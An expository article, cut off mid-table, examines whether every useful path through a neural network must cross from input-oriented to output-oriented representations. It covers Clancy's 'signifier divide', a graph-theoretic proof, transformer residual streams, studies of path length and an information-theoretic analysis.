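# Must useful paths through a neural network cross from input-oriented to output-oriented representations?

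## The claim and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through many small calculations, whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Between the input, such as pixels or words, and the output, such as a label, movement or next word, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Some clearly track the input, such as a number in an image model that rises whenever a curved line appears at a certain spot in the picture. Others, close to the end, clearly govern the output. One view holds that every route through the network that contributes to its performance must contain a point where the numbers stop representing the input and start representing the output. Joshua Clancy, an independent researcher, argued for this view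 in a post on the forum LessWrong in early 2024, and a group of engineers made a similar claim about language models in 2026.

### Networks, paths and representations

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

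The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for *f*, called ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. During training, a loss function scores the network's outputs against a target. A procedure called backpropagation then computes how to adjust each weight and bias to improve the score, without anyone deciding in advance what a given neuron should respond to.

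A toy robot can illustrate most of the terms. It has a camera, a microphone and two wheels, and training has set its weights so that it flees from danger. A neuron called *size* becomes active when a large shape fills the camera's view, and a neuron called *motion* becomes active when something in the view moves. Both feed a neuron called *threat*, which becomes active only when both are active. *Threat* feeds *run*, which drives the wheels. The microphone also feeds *run* directly, so a loud bang starts the wheels without input from the camera.

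A path is a chain of connected computations that starts at the network's input and ends at its output. The robot has six of them. Four start at the camera, pass through either *size* or *motion*, then through *threat* and *run*, and end at the left or the right wheel. The other two start at the microphone and go straight to *run*, then to one of the wheels. The microphone's wire is a skip connection, a connection that carries activity past one or more layers. A path is useful if removing or altering it makes the network's outputs worse on its task. Cutting the microphone's wire stops the robot from fleeing bangs, so the paths along that wire are useful. If the robot also had a neuron that tracked the colour of the floor but fed *run* too weakly to ever change what the wheels did, the paths through that neuron would not be useful.

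A representation is an internal activity pattern that varies systematically with something and is used by later computation. It may occupy one neuron, part of what one neuron does, or a group of neurons. A representation is input-oriented if it is better described by its causes in the input than by its effects on the output, and output-oriented if the reverse is true. *Size* is input-oriented because "a large shape is in view" describes it almost completely, while an account of its effect on the wheels would have to mention *motion*, *threat* and the microphone. *Run* is output-oriented because "the wheels turn" describes it, while a list of the occasions for running would have no clear end. The transition is the place on a path where representations change from input-oriented to output-oriented. It falls between *threat* and *run* on the robot's camera paths, and at the first step on the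 microphone paths. "Better described" is still imprecise here, and each way of measuring the transition defines it exactly but differently.

Language models have a structure that needs a little more explaining. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that handle text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. The vector starts out as a learned code for the token, called its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vector, and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds its result. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is

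*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*x*ₗ)

where *x*ₗ is the vector as it enters layer *l* and *F*ₗ stands for what the layer computes. This running vector, to which every layer adds its result, is the residual stream. Engineers first introduced the addition because it makes deep networks easier to train. It has a side effect that matters for the question of transitions: whatever the vector held at the start stays in the sum unless some later layer cancels it.

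Every layer has a skip connection around it, so a two-layer transformer has four paths at a single token position: through both layers, through only the first, through only the second, and around both. Each added layer doubles the count, so twenty layers give more than a million paths. The vector at any given depth combines the contributions of many paths up to that point.

The usual training task for these models is next-token prediction. At every position in a text at once, the model assigns probabilities to the next token based on the tokens up to that position. The vector at each position therefore starts as the embedding of one token and should end as a prediction of the next. In "The cat sat on the mat", for example, the vector that starts as the embedding of "cat" should end as a prediction of "sat".

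### Clancy's argument

Clancy makes his claim about a class much wider than neural networks. His "learning networks" are all systems that turn inputs into outputs and change internally in response to some measure of how good the outputs are. He includes gene regulation, economies and brains. He assumes that the network has no loops and that training has already made it good at its task, and he excludes cases such as a network that earns its reward by answering 42 to everything. He holds that such a network has a "signifier divide", before which the network's input best describes the representations and after which its output does. Anyone who follows a valuable pathway (a useful path, as defined above) from one end to the other is, in his words, "guaranteed to cross the signifier divide".

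He builds the case out of several deductions, which reduce to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A representation models something external, and a network has only two sources of external things to model: what its input presents and what its output brings about. Every representation must therefore concern one or the other.
2. A part of the network has value only if it lies on a path from input to output and does useful work in both directions. What comes into it must help to recognise some condition in the input, and what goes out of it must cause a helpful change in the output.
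3. Representations near the input have simpler descriptions in terms of their causes, and representations near the output have simpler descriptions in terms of their effects.
4. Every valuable path therefore starts among representations of the input, finishes among representations of the output, and crosses from the first to the second somewhere between.

He defends premise 1 least, saying only that no other source exists within his model. Later in the same post, he allows for parts with a "helper" role, which reduce noise, provide a backup or pass a signal along unchanged without representing anything external themselves. He does not treat such parts as a counterexample because he thinks they usually carry some representation as well.

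Premise 2 rests on Clancy's definition of value. The loss function determines which outputs are better, and any part of the network has value to the extent that its own small mapping improves the score of the whole. Clancy's unit is the "inout", any set of parameters that takes something in and puts something out, from a fraction of a neuron to the entire network. He uses it instead of the neuron partly because a single neuron can stand for different things on different occasions. A neuron in an image model may respond to both cars and cats' legs, and later neurons can distinguish the two by what else is active. Some inouts take in signals about the situation and put out a signal that commands a response. Clancy calls this the prescription niche, and here the divide between input-oriented and output-oriented representations runs through a single unit rather than between two.

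The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Clancy admits that one can always describe a representation in terms of either the input or the output. An edge or curve detector in the first layers of an image model has some effect on the final output, but describing that effect would take an enormous tangle of conditions, whereas "there is a curve here" is short. For the output end, he imagines a network that produces pictures and has a neuron that makes it draw a curve in a certain place. A list of the 60,000 inputs that activate the neuron would teach a reader very little. The premise therefore compares the lengths of two causal descriptions. He gives no way to measure either length, and a philosopher may well ask whether the shorter description determines what a representation is about.

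He adds a second line of support, which he calls behavioural modularisation. Many different situations call for walking. A network does better to connect them all to one walking module than to build walking anew for each, and since training improves whatever is already in place, Clancy considers this sort of reuse close to inevitable. If twenty unrelated situations activate a neuron that makes an animal run, the sensible name for the neuron is "run". The same reuse leads him to a version of the divide in terms of information: as one moves forward, representations gain information about the input until the divide, and after it they lose information, because a response that many situations share no longer reveals which of them occurred. He supposes a mirror image for information about the output. (Whether information can in fact rise and fall in this way is a separate matter with a mathematics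 of its own.)

Clancy also derives predictions from the modular picture. He distinguishes detectors from triggers. A detector is a neuron that needs a combination of inputs, so it is active less often than they are. Any one of several inputs can set off a trigger, so it is active more often than they are. In the toy robot, *threat* is a detector and *run* is a trigger. Clancy expects the number of detectors to fall markedly at the divide, and a cluster of triggers fed by unrelated situations to mark where the output side begins. He recognises that a trigger by itself would prove little, because he also expects many of them early in image networks, where they help the network recognise a pattern whatever its colour or size.

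### His qualifications

Clancy surrounds the guarantee with a good many reservations, and some of them change what the claim amounts to.

The divide may be blurred. A network that catches a ball might represent the ball's position, size and speed early on, and the position the hand should take and the moment of impact towards the end. If a smooth transformation leads from one set of quantities to the other, there is no clear point at which the representation stops being about the ball and starts being about the hand. By contrast, a rule such as "if a large thing moves, run" has a sharp boundary. Clancy thinks that smooth transformations pervade all networks trained by backpropagation and doubts that the divide in them is ever truly sharp, though he expects it to be sharper for abstract decisions, such as to try to catch the ball, than for the detailed guidance of the hand.

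The location of the signifier divide may also differ from path to path. Some networks have long and short paths side by side. One example is the U-Net, an image-processing design with skip connections from early layers to late ones. He says each useful path in such a network has its own divide. The location within a network also depends on the task. The divide is closer to the output when the input is rich and the output meagre, because most of the work is recognising things, and closer to the input when the proportions are reversed. He also allows for "micro" divides on either side of the main one, for instance where recognising a face feeds back to help recognise a half-hidden nose.

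Finally, the divide may be absent. In a network that labels photographs as "cat" or "dog", the output is itself a representation of the input, so there is no separate response to represent. In the generator of a generative adversarial network, which turns random noise into a convincing picture, the input means nothing and everything of interest belongs to the output. The possibility that the divide is absent is hard to square with a guarantee that every valuable path crosses it, since an image classifier has many valuable paths. Clancy's remarks about location suggest how he might reconcile the two. On this reading, the classifier is an extreme case in which the divide is so close to the output that there is "no substantial output side". A path through the classifier would then still cross the divide, but only when it reached the output.

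The post contains no measurements. Clancy says that testing his model was beyond the post's scope and that the necessary software did not yet exist. He also says the deduction of the signifier divide is the part of his theory most likely to be wrong, although he thinks someone is more likely to improve it than to dismiss it altogether.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*. A language model's vector starts out representing the current token but has to predict the next one. They argue that a trained next-token predictor must therefore pass, at some depth, from representations anchored to the current token to representations oriented towards the next. They allow that the change may be gradual and only loosely defined, and that different tokens in one text may change at different depths.

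Lys and his co-authors make a narrower claim than Clancy's, and they support it with layer-by-layer measurements of existing models. They use "the input" to mean the token at one position and "the output" to mean the token after it, while Clancy means anything the input presents and anything the output does. Their claim is also about the state of the residual stream at a given depth, which combines many paths, whereas Clancy's is about each path. The combined state could change while some of those paths behave quite differently from the total.

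### Three claims under one name

Clancy defines one division in the network, guarantees that every path crosses it, and describes what happens on either side. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the other two.

The every-path claim is that each useful path contains a transition somewhere. One useful path without a transition would refute it, and an average over a whole layer cannot establish it. It is the only one of the three claims that Clancy says is guaranteed.

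According to the common-place claim, all useful paths cross at the same place, so one could draw a single line through the network with input-oriented representations on one side and output-oriented ones on the other. The wording of Clancy's definition suggests this, but he withdraws the suggestion in his remark about U-Nets. Whether the claim holds depends on what "place" means. If it means the number of steps from the input, the toy robot is a counterexample, because its microphone paths cross at the first step and its camera paths after two neurons. If it means a boundary that may pass through different layers on different paths, the robot satisfies the claim, because a line drawn just in front of *run* marks the crossing on all six paths. For a transformer, people usually mean a layer or a narrow band of layers, and the variation between tokens that Lys and his co-authors allow for already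 makes that version harder to defend.

The different-work claim is that the two sides perform different kinds of computation. According to Clancy, the input side compresses, discarding detail until it has isolated the patterns that matter. The output side expands, which he compares to an order from the head of a company gaining practical detail as it passes down to the people who carry it out. The different-work claim could be false even if every path had a transition, because the vectors in a language model might come to resemble the next token while all the layers did much the same kind of computation. It could also be true of a network where the every-path claim is false. For example, early layers might mostly collect context and late layers mostly determine the answer, while a few useful paths skip the early layers or the late ones.

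### Why the location matters

People who study a model's internals usually want to use what they find. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty, hallucination or bias and redesigning them. Anyone who attempts this has to choose where to look in a network with dozens of layers.

The robot shows why it matters which representation is monitored or altered. Monitoring *run* reveals every flight but not whether a dog or a bang caused it, while monitoring *threat* reveals the dog but misses every flight caused by a noise. Silencing *threat* stops the robot from fleeing dogs but not bangs, and silencing *run* stops it from fleeing anything, including things it should flee. With a language model, the stakes are higher and the layout is unknown. To tell a lie from an honest mistake, a monitor would presumably need evidence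 of both what the model represents about the question and the answer it is about to give. A reading from only one side of the transition might supply only one of these.

How useful the transition is to an engineer depends on which of the three claims holds. If the common-place claim holds, she could locate one layer once and use it for every task. If only the every-path claim holds, she knows that a transition exists but has to search for it separately on each path she cares about. The different-work claim would affect her choice of method. A standard way to describe a neuron in an image model is to synthesise the picture that activates it most strongly, which describes the neuron by its causes. That method suits *size* or *motion*, but it would work badly for *run*, where it is better to force the neuron on and watch the wheels.

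Lys and colleagues proposed weakening the skip connection after the transition by multiplying *x*ₗ in the update rule by a factor smaller than one. They suspected that what remains of the current token in the residual stream interferes when the model has to choose the next one. The proposal requires choosing a layer, but they note that the transition has no sharply defined layer. Tokens within a single sequence may shift at different depths, so weakening the connection from any fixed depth can start too early for some tokens and too late for others.

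## When a path is certain to cross

One can restate Clancy's guarantee as a theorem about graphs that takes a few lines to prove. Most of the dispute is about the theorem's assumptions, and the proof doesn't establish how often a path crosses or where.

### The proof

We can draw the network as a directed graph in which each node is a representation, and a connection leads from one node to another wherever the network computes the second directly from the first. The graph has no cycles. We label every node either I for input-oriented or O for output-oriented. The proof works with any rule for choosing the labels, so how to choose them is a separate problem. A connection crosses if the labels at its two ends differ. It crosses forwards if it leads from I to O, and backwards if it leads from O to I.

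Take a path through the nodes *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, where *v*₀ has the label I and *v*ₘ has the label O. Let *v*ₖ be the first node on the path with the label O, which must exist because *v*ₘ has that label. It cannot be *v*₀, so a node *v*ₖ₋₁ comes just before it. That node must have the label I, because *v*ₖ is the first with the label O. The connection from *v*ₖ₋₁ to *v*ₖ therefore crosses forwards. On the toy robot's camera paths, *v*ₖ is *run*.

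The same reasoning covers all paths at once. Every path from an I input to an O output contains at least one connection that crosses forwards, so together these connections form a cut, a set of nodes or connections that every path from input to output must pass through. In the robot, the cut consists of the two wires into *run*. The loose version of the common-place claim, in which the boundary may pass through different layers on different paths, therefore follows from the labels alone.

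The proof does not depend on learning or usefulness. A chain with three intermediate nodes allows eight ways of labelling them, and all eight contain a forward crossing, so even random labels for those nodes produce one. A path also crosses if the network's weights are random or if it runs through the robot's idle floor-colour neuron. Clancy's premises about value and training are therefore not needed to prove the crossing. If they have a role, it is to justify the labels, by showing that every node on a valuable path fits one of the two and that the ends of the path fit different ones.

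### Nodes that fit neither label, or both

If some nodes are neither I nor O, the theorem fails on a three-node path that runs I, neither, O, because no connection goes from I to O. Clancy's helper parts could occupy the middle position. He argues that they usually carry some representation too, but a single exception on a useful path is enough to break the guarantee.

Lys and colleagues found such a stretch in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. At each layer, they identified the token whose embedding was nearest to the residual stream. At one position in an article about the Fourier transform, the nearest token in the early layers was usually the current word, "into". In the last few layers it was "its", a plausible next word. In the middle layers, the nearest tokens were oddities such as "AddTagHelper", a scrap of programming code. These layers may well represent something that this method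 cannot decode, so the example does not prove that their states are oriented to neither input nor output. But by this measure, the path does not go directly from input-oriented to output-oriented states.

A weaker result still holds when nodes can have the third label, "neither". Every path still has a last I node before its first O node, and any nodes between those two are neither. The transition can therefore span many connections instead of one, and the proof doesn't limit its length. In the extreme case, only the input is I and only the output is O, so the transition spans the whole interior of the network.

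Other nodes may deserve both labels, like the units in Clancy's prescription niche that take in a situation and put out a command. The theorem still holds if we split such a node into an input half labeled I and an output half labeled O, because the connection between the halves is then a crossing. This works well for one node. But if three such nodes follow one another, the labels along the path become I, I, O, I, O, I, O, O, with three forward crossings and two backward ones, where most people would see one gradual passage.

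Real networks contain plausible cases. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed very small transformers built only from attention heads, the components that copy information from the vector at one token position to the vector at another. Many of the heads made an earlier token more likely to come next. Using a summary statistic they consider imperfect, Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model seemed to do a significant amount of this copying. If such a head carries the name "Potter" forward, "Potter occurred earlier" and "Potter becomes more likely" describe what it carries about equally well and briefly. Clancy's test of which description is simpler therefore doesn't settle whether the representation is input-oriented or output-oriented.

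### Classifiers and generators

The proof also needs the ends of the path to have different labels. If both ends have the same label, the path can keep that label throughout and never cross. This is the case in Clancy's two exceptions, where both ends are I in his photograph classifier and O in his generator of pictures from noise.

Deciding which networks are exceptions is harder than it looks. Suppose an engineer wires the output of a trained cat-and-dog classifier to a flap that opens only for cats. "Open the flap" then fairly describes what the final neuron does, so the network should have acquired a transition, although none of its weights or activations has changed. Clancy could answer that the loss function determines what an output is for, and that this network's loss rewarded correct labels. But the engineer could train a second network from the start to work the flap, using the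 same photographs and numerically the same loss. The two networks could end up with identical weights, yet on Clancy's account only one of them would have a signifier divide.

An output that looks like an action can also be read as a description. The robot's wheels turn when there is danger, so one could say they describe the scene as dangerous, much as the classifier describes it as containing a cat. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, which could be a description of the text so far or a step in writing more of it. Clancy insists that one cannot consider a network apart from its inputs and outputs, and he might accept that the divide depends partly on how people describe the task. But then the guarantee is not purely a fact about the network.

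Many generators take a written prompt as well as noise. Paths from the prompt start at I and must cross to O, while paths from the noise start at O and need not cross. But if the two kinds of path meet at a node with the label I, the noise path has crossed from O to I and must cross back later. So a path with the same label at both ends may still cross, though it doesn't have to.

A researcher who keeps the exceptions must decide whether a network's two ends have different labels before she looks inside it. If they do, and only two labels are available, nothing she finds inside could be evidence against a crossing. She could instead count the exceptions as crossings by placing a classifier's transition at its last step, as Clancy's remarks about location suggest. Every path would then cross by convention, whatever that step computes.

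A real test needs a labelling rule that is fixed in advance and can also return "neither" and "both". The test is whether that rule sorts the nodes on useful paths cleanly into two groups. Clancy's expectations about location are easier to falsify, since a measurement could show the divide close to the input in a network with rich inputs and meagre outputs.

### How many crossings, and at what depth

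If a path's ends have different labels, it crosses an odd number of times, because each crossing switches the label and an even number of switches would return the path to its starting label. This is the one-dimensional case of Sperner's lemma, a result in combinatorics. On a path that starts at I and ends at O, forward crossings outnumber backward ones by exactly one, so the path crosses exactly once if none of its connections leads from O back to I. The proof gives no reason to expect that paths in a trained network lack such connections.

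A graph of five nodes is enough to show how depth and number can vary. Let *x* be the input and *y* the output. Nodes *a* and *c* are in layer 1, *b* is in layer 2, and *y* is in layer 3. The input feeds *a* and *c*, *a* feeds *b*, and *b* feeds *y*. A skip connection links *c* directly to *y*, bypassing layer 2. Nodes *x*, *a* and *b* have the label I, and *c* and *y* have the label O.

| Path | Labels | Where it crosses |
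|---|---|---|
| *x* → *a* → *b* → *y* | I, I, I, O | between layer 2 and layer 3 |
| *x* → *c* → *y* | I, O, O | between the input and layer 1 |

No line between two layers separates the I nodes from the O nodes, because layer 1 contains one of each. The connections from *x* to *c* and from *b* to *y* still form a cut between the I and O nodes, but one comes before layer 1 and the other comes after it. Adding a connection from *c* to *b* without changing the labels creates a third path, *x* → *c* → *b* → *y*, which crosses from I to O, back to I, and then to O again.

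For all paths to cross at the same depth, every node up to some layer must have the label I and every node after it must have the label O. Skip connections don't change this, because a connection that jumps over the boundary still crosses it. The condition is strict, since a layer of a large network has thousands of neurons and a single neuron on the wrong side of the boundary violates the condition if it lies on a useful path. Researchers who report a transition at a certain layer usually mean something less strict, such as the depth by which most of the activity has become output-oriented.

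### Cuts and the direct path in a transformer

Whether a transformer layer is a cut depends on what the graph's nodes are. If they are the results that the layers compute, no single layer is a cut, because the skip connection carries activity around it. The residual stream is a better choice, since everything that later layers receive from earlier ones passes through it. Even then, a layer is a cut only if it includes the residual-stream vectors at all token positions.

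Attention heads can move a path from one position to another, so a transition in the vector at one position reflects only the paths that have reached that position so far. In "The cat sat on the mat", a path can start at "cat", stay at that position for ten layers, and then move through a head in the eleventh layer to the second "the", where it helps predict "mat". Someone who studied only the vector at the second "the" after layer five would miss that path.

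The shortest path in a transformer poses a stranger problem. Elhage and his co-authors began with a model that has no layers at all:

scores = *W*ᵤ*W*ₑ*t*

Here *t* stands for the current token, the embedding matrix *W*ₑ turns it into a vector, and the output matrix *W*ᵤ turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Adding one layer of heads, and leaving out some details, gives

scores = *W*ᵤ(1 + *H*₁ + *H*₂ + …)*W*ₑ*t* = *W*ᵤ*W*ₑ*t* + *W*ᵤ*H*₁*W*ₑ*t* + *W*ᵤ*H*₂*W*ₑ*t* + …

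where the 1 is the skip connection, each *H* is what one head does, and *t* now covers all the tokens in the text. Multiplying out the bracket turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. The first term, *W*ᵤ*W*ₑ*t*, is the direct path, and every transformer has one. It has access only to the current token, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which. In larger models it often seems to help with pairs that general rules of grammar do not cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

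There is some evidence that this path is useful, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues removed the paths that run through two heads in succession from a two-layer model, while holding fixed which positions each head drew on. The loss hardly changed. They concluded that efforts to understand the model's predictions should focus on the direct path and the paths through single heads, though they suspected that longer chains might matter more in larger models.

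On the direct path, the only node between the embedding matrix *W*ₑ and the output matrix *W*ᵤ is the vector that the first produces and the second receives. If that vector is labelled I, because it is a code for the current token, the path crosses in the output matrix. If it is labelled O, because the output matrix turns it straight into a prediction, the path crosses in the embedding matrix. The model's behaviour along this path cannot show which label is right, because it depends only on the product of the two matrices, a large table with a score for every pair of tokens. For any invertible matrix *R*, replacing the pair with *W*ᵤ*R*⁻¹ and *RW*ₑ shifts work from one matrix to the other without changing any score. The theorem still guarantees a crossing, but the crossing lies inside this product, which contains no intermediate representation.

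The first layer's heads also receive the same vector, and on their paths it serves as a record of the current token. Its label may therefore differ from path to path, which the proof ruled out by giving each node one label. If labels belong to a node *on a path*, each path still crosses somewhere, but one can no longer divide the nodes into two groups.

Treating directions in the residual stream as separate nodes might help, because it would avoid some conflicts over labels. A residual stream vector has many dimensions, and Elhage and his co-authors point out that layers can use different directions within it to send different information to different later layers. In the models they examined, the embedding matrix and the output matrix shared some directions, and each also used directions that the other didn't. But if directions are nodes, one depth of the network may contain both I nodes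 and O nodes, like layer 1 of the five-node graph.

### Which path lengths matter

Each block with a skip connection around it doubles the number of paths, so a network of *n* such blocks has 2ⁿ paths. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie investigated which paths matter in image classifiers. Their main example had 54 blocks and so about 18 quadrillion paths. More than 95% of these go through 19 to 35 blocks, for the same reason that 54 coin tosses usually give 19 to 35 heads.

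The gradient, the signal that training sends backwards from the output to adjust the weights, had a very different distribution. Veit and his colleagues picked paths of each length at random in the trained network, sent the gradient back along one path at a time, and measured how much reached the input. The amount fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. When they multiplied it by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that the paths in use were about as short as those that had carried the gradient. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

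The gradient shows how strongly training can act along a path, but the deletion experiments in the same paper are better evidence of what paths contribute to the trained network's outputs. Deleting any one layer from VGG, an older network without skip connections, reduced it to guessing. Deleting one block from the 54-block network removes half of its paths, yet the error hardly changed unless the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting twenty blocks did severe damage. If a path is useful only when removing it makes the outputs worse, very few individual paths in such a network may be useful, even though the network can't do without them collectively.

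Short paths also make it less likely that all paths change at the same layer. Veit and colleagues give a formula for the fraction of paths of a given length that avoid a given number of blocks. For paths of ten blocks in their network, it implies that about one in ten avoids any particular stretch of ten blocks. If the transition seemed to occupy blocks 21 to 30, about a tenth of these paths would pass through that region on skip connections alone, which compute nothing.

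Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, extended the counting to transformers made only of attention heads. With *L* layers of *H* heads, the number of paths through exactly *l* heads is the number of ways to choose *l* layers out of *L*, multiplied by *H*ˡ. Twelve layers of twelve heads allow about 23 trillion paths, one of which skips every layer. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, a network of heads without skip connections makes the vectors at all token positions nearly identical after a few layers. Because long paths alone would lose the differences between tokens, they infer that attention networks with skip connections depend heavily on short paths.

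Later work has weakened the case for viewing a residual network as many short, nearly independent paths. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) also compares the network to an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose answers are combined, but describes one that changes during training and keeps the advantage of depth. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) notes that this kind of research does not identify which interactions between blocks contribute to a particular prediction.

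The most direct challenge concerns language models. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolated what layers compute only in combination. For two layers *i* and *j*, with *j* the later, the joint part is

*F*ⱼ(*x* + *F*ᵢ(*x*)) − *F*ⱼ(*x*)

which is the difference that layer *i*'s result makes to what layer *j* adds. If it is zero, the layers work independently. They extended the definition to groups of up to six neighbouring layers, always subtracting whatever smaller groups could account for, and applied it to seven models. Relative to what the last layer of the group adds, the joint part grew during training for every model and every group size. They then subtracted it from the residual stream, and compared the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length. The joint part mattered more in all 35 comparisons. In one model with 6.9 billion parameters,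 deleting the joint part of three layers multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 809, while the random deletion only doubled it. In another model the gaps were small, for instance a factor of 1.1 against 1.04. The test covers only neighbouring layers, and skipping layers puts the model in states it would not normally reach.

These results make it hard to treat a path as contributing on its own. In the toy robot, for example, *threat* needs both *size* and *motion*, so the path through *size* has no effect on the wheels unless the path through *motion* is also active. This dependence doesn't affect the crossing theorem, which is about routes in a drawing, but it does affect the claim about *useful* paths, because evidence for that claim has to come from removing or altering paths, and the effect of removing one depends on the others.

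### From a point to a band

So far we have assumed that each node has a label, but most measurements give a number. Suppose each node on a path has a score from 0 (purely input-oriented) to 1 (purely output-oriented). We can then choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and label every node that reaches it O. The theorem guarantees a crossing for any threshold above the first node's score and no higher than the last node's, but the location of the crossing may depend on the threshold.

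If the nine nodes on a path have scores of 0.02, 0.06, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.98, a threshold of 0.5 puts the crossing just before the fifth node, and a threshold of 0.8 puts it just before the seventh. With two thresholds, the nodes between them can be left unlabelled as a transition, but its width still depends on the thresholds chosen. The transition contains one node with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, three with 0.2 and 0.8, and five, more than half the path, with 0.1 and 0.9. If the scores had instead jumped from 0.02 to 0.98 in one step, it would have contained no nodes for any of these choices. A claim that a transition is sharp therefore means little unless it holds over a wide range of thresholds.

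The guarantee weakens with depth. If the score rises by 0.96 over eight connections, at least one connection must raise it by 0.12 or more. If it rises by the same amount over 64 connections, the largest guaranteed step is only 0.015, which is too small to call a divide.

The residual stream is another reason to expect gradual change, because the state at each depth contains the sum of everything before it. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured how similar the states at different layers are and summarized the result as a number that ranges from 1, if all the states are alike, to the number of layers, *L*, if they are unrelated. Even if every layer added something equally large and unrelated to the rest, the sums would overlap so much that the number would be 2*L*/(*L* + 1), which is less than 2. In models with at least seven billion parameters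 and 32 to 64 layers, the number was between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that most layers are idle. Their similarity measure also ignores rotations of the whole space, so it could miss a switch from one code to another.

Lys and colleagues faced the threshold problem in their own data. They first used a threshold rule, counting how often the current or next token was among the five nearest to the model's internal state. To avoid relying on a threshold, they added a continuous score that places the state on a line from the current token's embedding, at 0, to the next token's, at 1. This score also showed a gradual transition, but it was averaged over many tokens, and averaging can produce one that no single token goes through. If eight tokens each switch abruptly from 0 to 1, the first after layer one, the second after layer two, and so on, their mean score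 rises by an eighth per layer even though no token changes gradually.

Tokens settle at different depths. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports the depth at which the prediction decoded from each token's state settles, for six language models. The share of tokens that settle in the last quarter of the layers ranges from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. Even in gpt-oss-20B, about one token in seven settles before then, so the model's average curve would slope over many layers even if every token switched in a single step.

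## Information about the input and about the output

To measure the transition, we could score each representation by how much information it carries about the input and about the output. If early representations carried a lot about the input and little about the output, and late ones did the opposite, we could plot both amounts against depth and place the transition where the curves cross. Clancy describes his signifier divide partly in these terms. With the standard definition of information, however, the curves cannot cross in an ordinary network. They can cross if we count only the information that a limited decoder can extract, but the crossing point then depends on the decoder.

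### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

The sum runs over all the values *x* that the quantity can take, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of each. The result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four independent tosses have 4 bits, and a toss whose result is certain has none. The conditional entropy *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who has observed *Z*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

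*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Z*)

*Z* provides as much information about *X* as *X* does about *Z*. This mutual information is zero if the two are independent, and it equals *H*(*X*) if *Z* determines *X*.

The data processing inequality states that no calculation on *X* can increase the information it carries about something else. For any function *t*,

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

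Anyone who has *X* can compute *t*(*X*), so having both leaves the same uncertainty about *Y* as having *X* alone. Keeping only *t*(*X*) can increase that uncertainty but not reduce it. *H*(*Y* | *t*(*X*)) is therefore at least as large as *H*(*Y* | *X*), and subtracting each from *H*(*Y*) proves the inequality.

### Why the curves cannot cross

Let *X* be a random input to a trained network and *T* the activity of one whole layer. The layer has to be a cut, which in a transformer means the residual stream at all token positions. In a deterministic network, one that always gives the same output for the same input, the following holds at every depth:

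- The information about the network's own output is constant. The rest of the network computes the output from *T*, so *T* determines it, and the information equals the output's entropy. If a classifier answers "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, the raw pixels contain one full bit about its answer, and so does every later layer.
- The information about the input never rises. The input determines *T*, so this information equals the entropy of *T*, and each layer can only keep it or reduce it. It stays constant if the layers are one-to-one, meaning that different states always lead to different states.
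- The information about the true answer never rises either. A photograph contains at least as much information about the animal in it as any layer of the classifier does, however badly one could guess the animal from a list of pixel values.

The output is a function of the input, so a layer never contains less information about the input than about the output, and the two curves cannot cross. They can meet, but only at a layer whose contents can be fully recovered from the output, and they stay equal in every later layer.

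When a program picks a language model's next token at random from its probabilities, it does so after the last layer, so the information about the chosen token is also the same at every depth. But if noise enters between layers, the layers after it can contain information about its effect on the output that earlier layers lack. Dropout, a training method, adds this kind of noise by switching off neurons at random, but engineers normally disable it after training.

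### Single units

A whole layer never carries more information about the input than the layer before it, so this information cannot rise up to the signifier divide and fall after it, as Clancy supposes. His mirror-image claim about the output also fails, because information about the output is constant from layer to layer. However, Clancy mostly discusses individual representations, and a single unit can carry more information than any one of the units that feed it.

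Suppose *a* and *b* are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A unit that computes *a* + 2*b* has a different value for each of the four combinations, so it carries 2 bits of information about the input, while *a* and *b* carry 1 bit each. A later unit that only indicates whether *a* and *b* differ carries 1 bit. Along the path from *a* through these two units, the information about the input rises from 1 bit to 2 and then falls back to 1, as Clancy describes. The data processing inequality still holds, because no unit carries more information about the input than the units feeding into it carry together.

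Clancy's explanation of the pattern is harder to defend. He attributes the rise to detectors and the fall to triggers, but for units that are either on or off, mutual information often moves in the opposite direction. The table gives examples for an input of four fair bits.

| Unit | How often it is on | Mutual information with the input | Information when it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input bit | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
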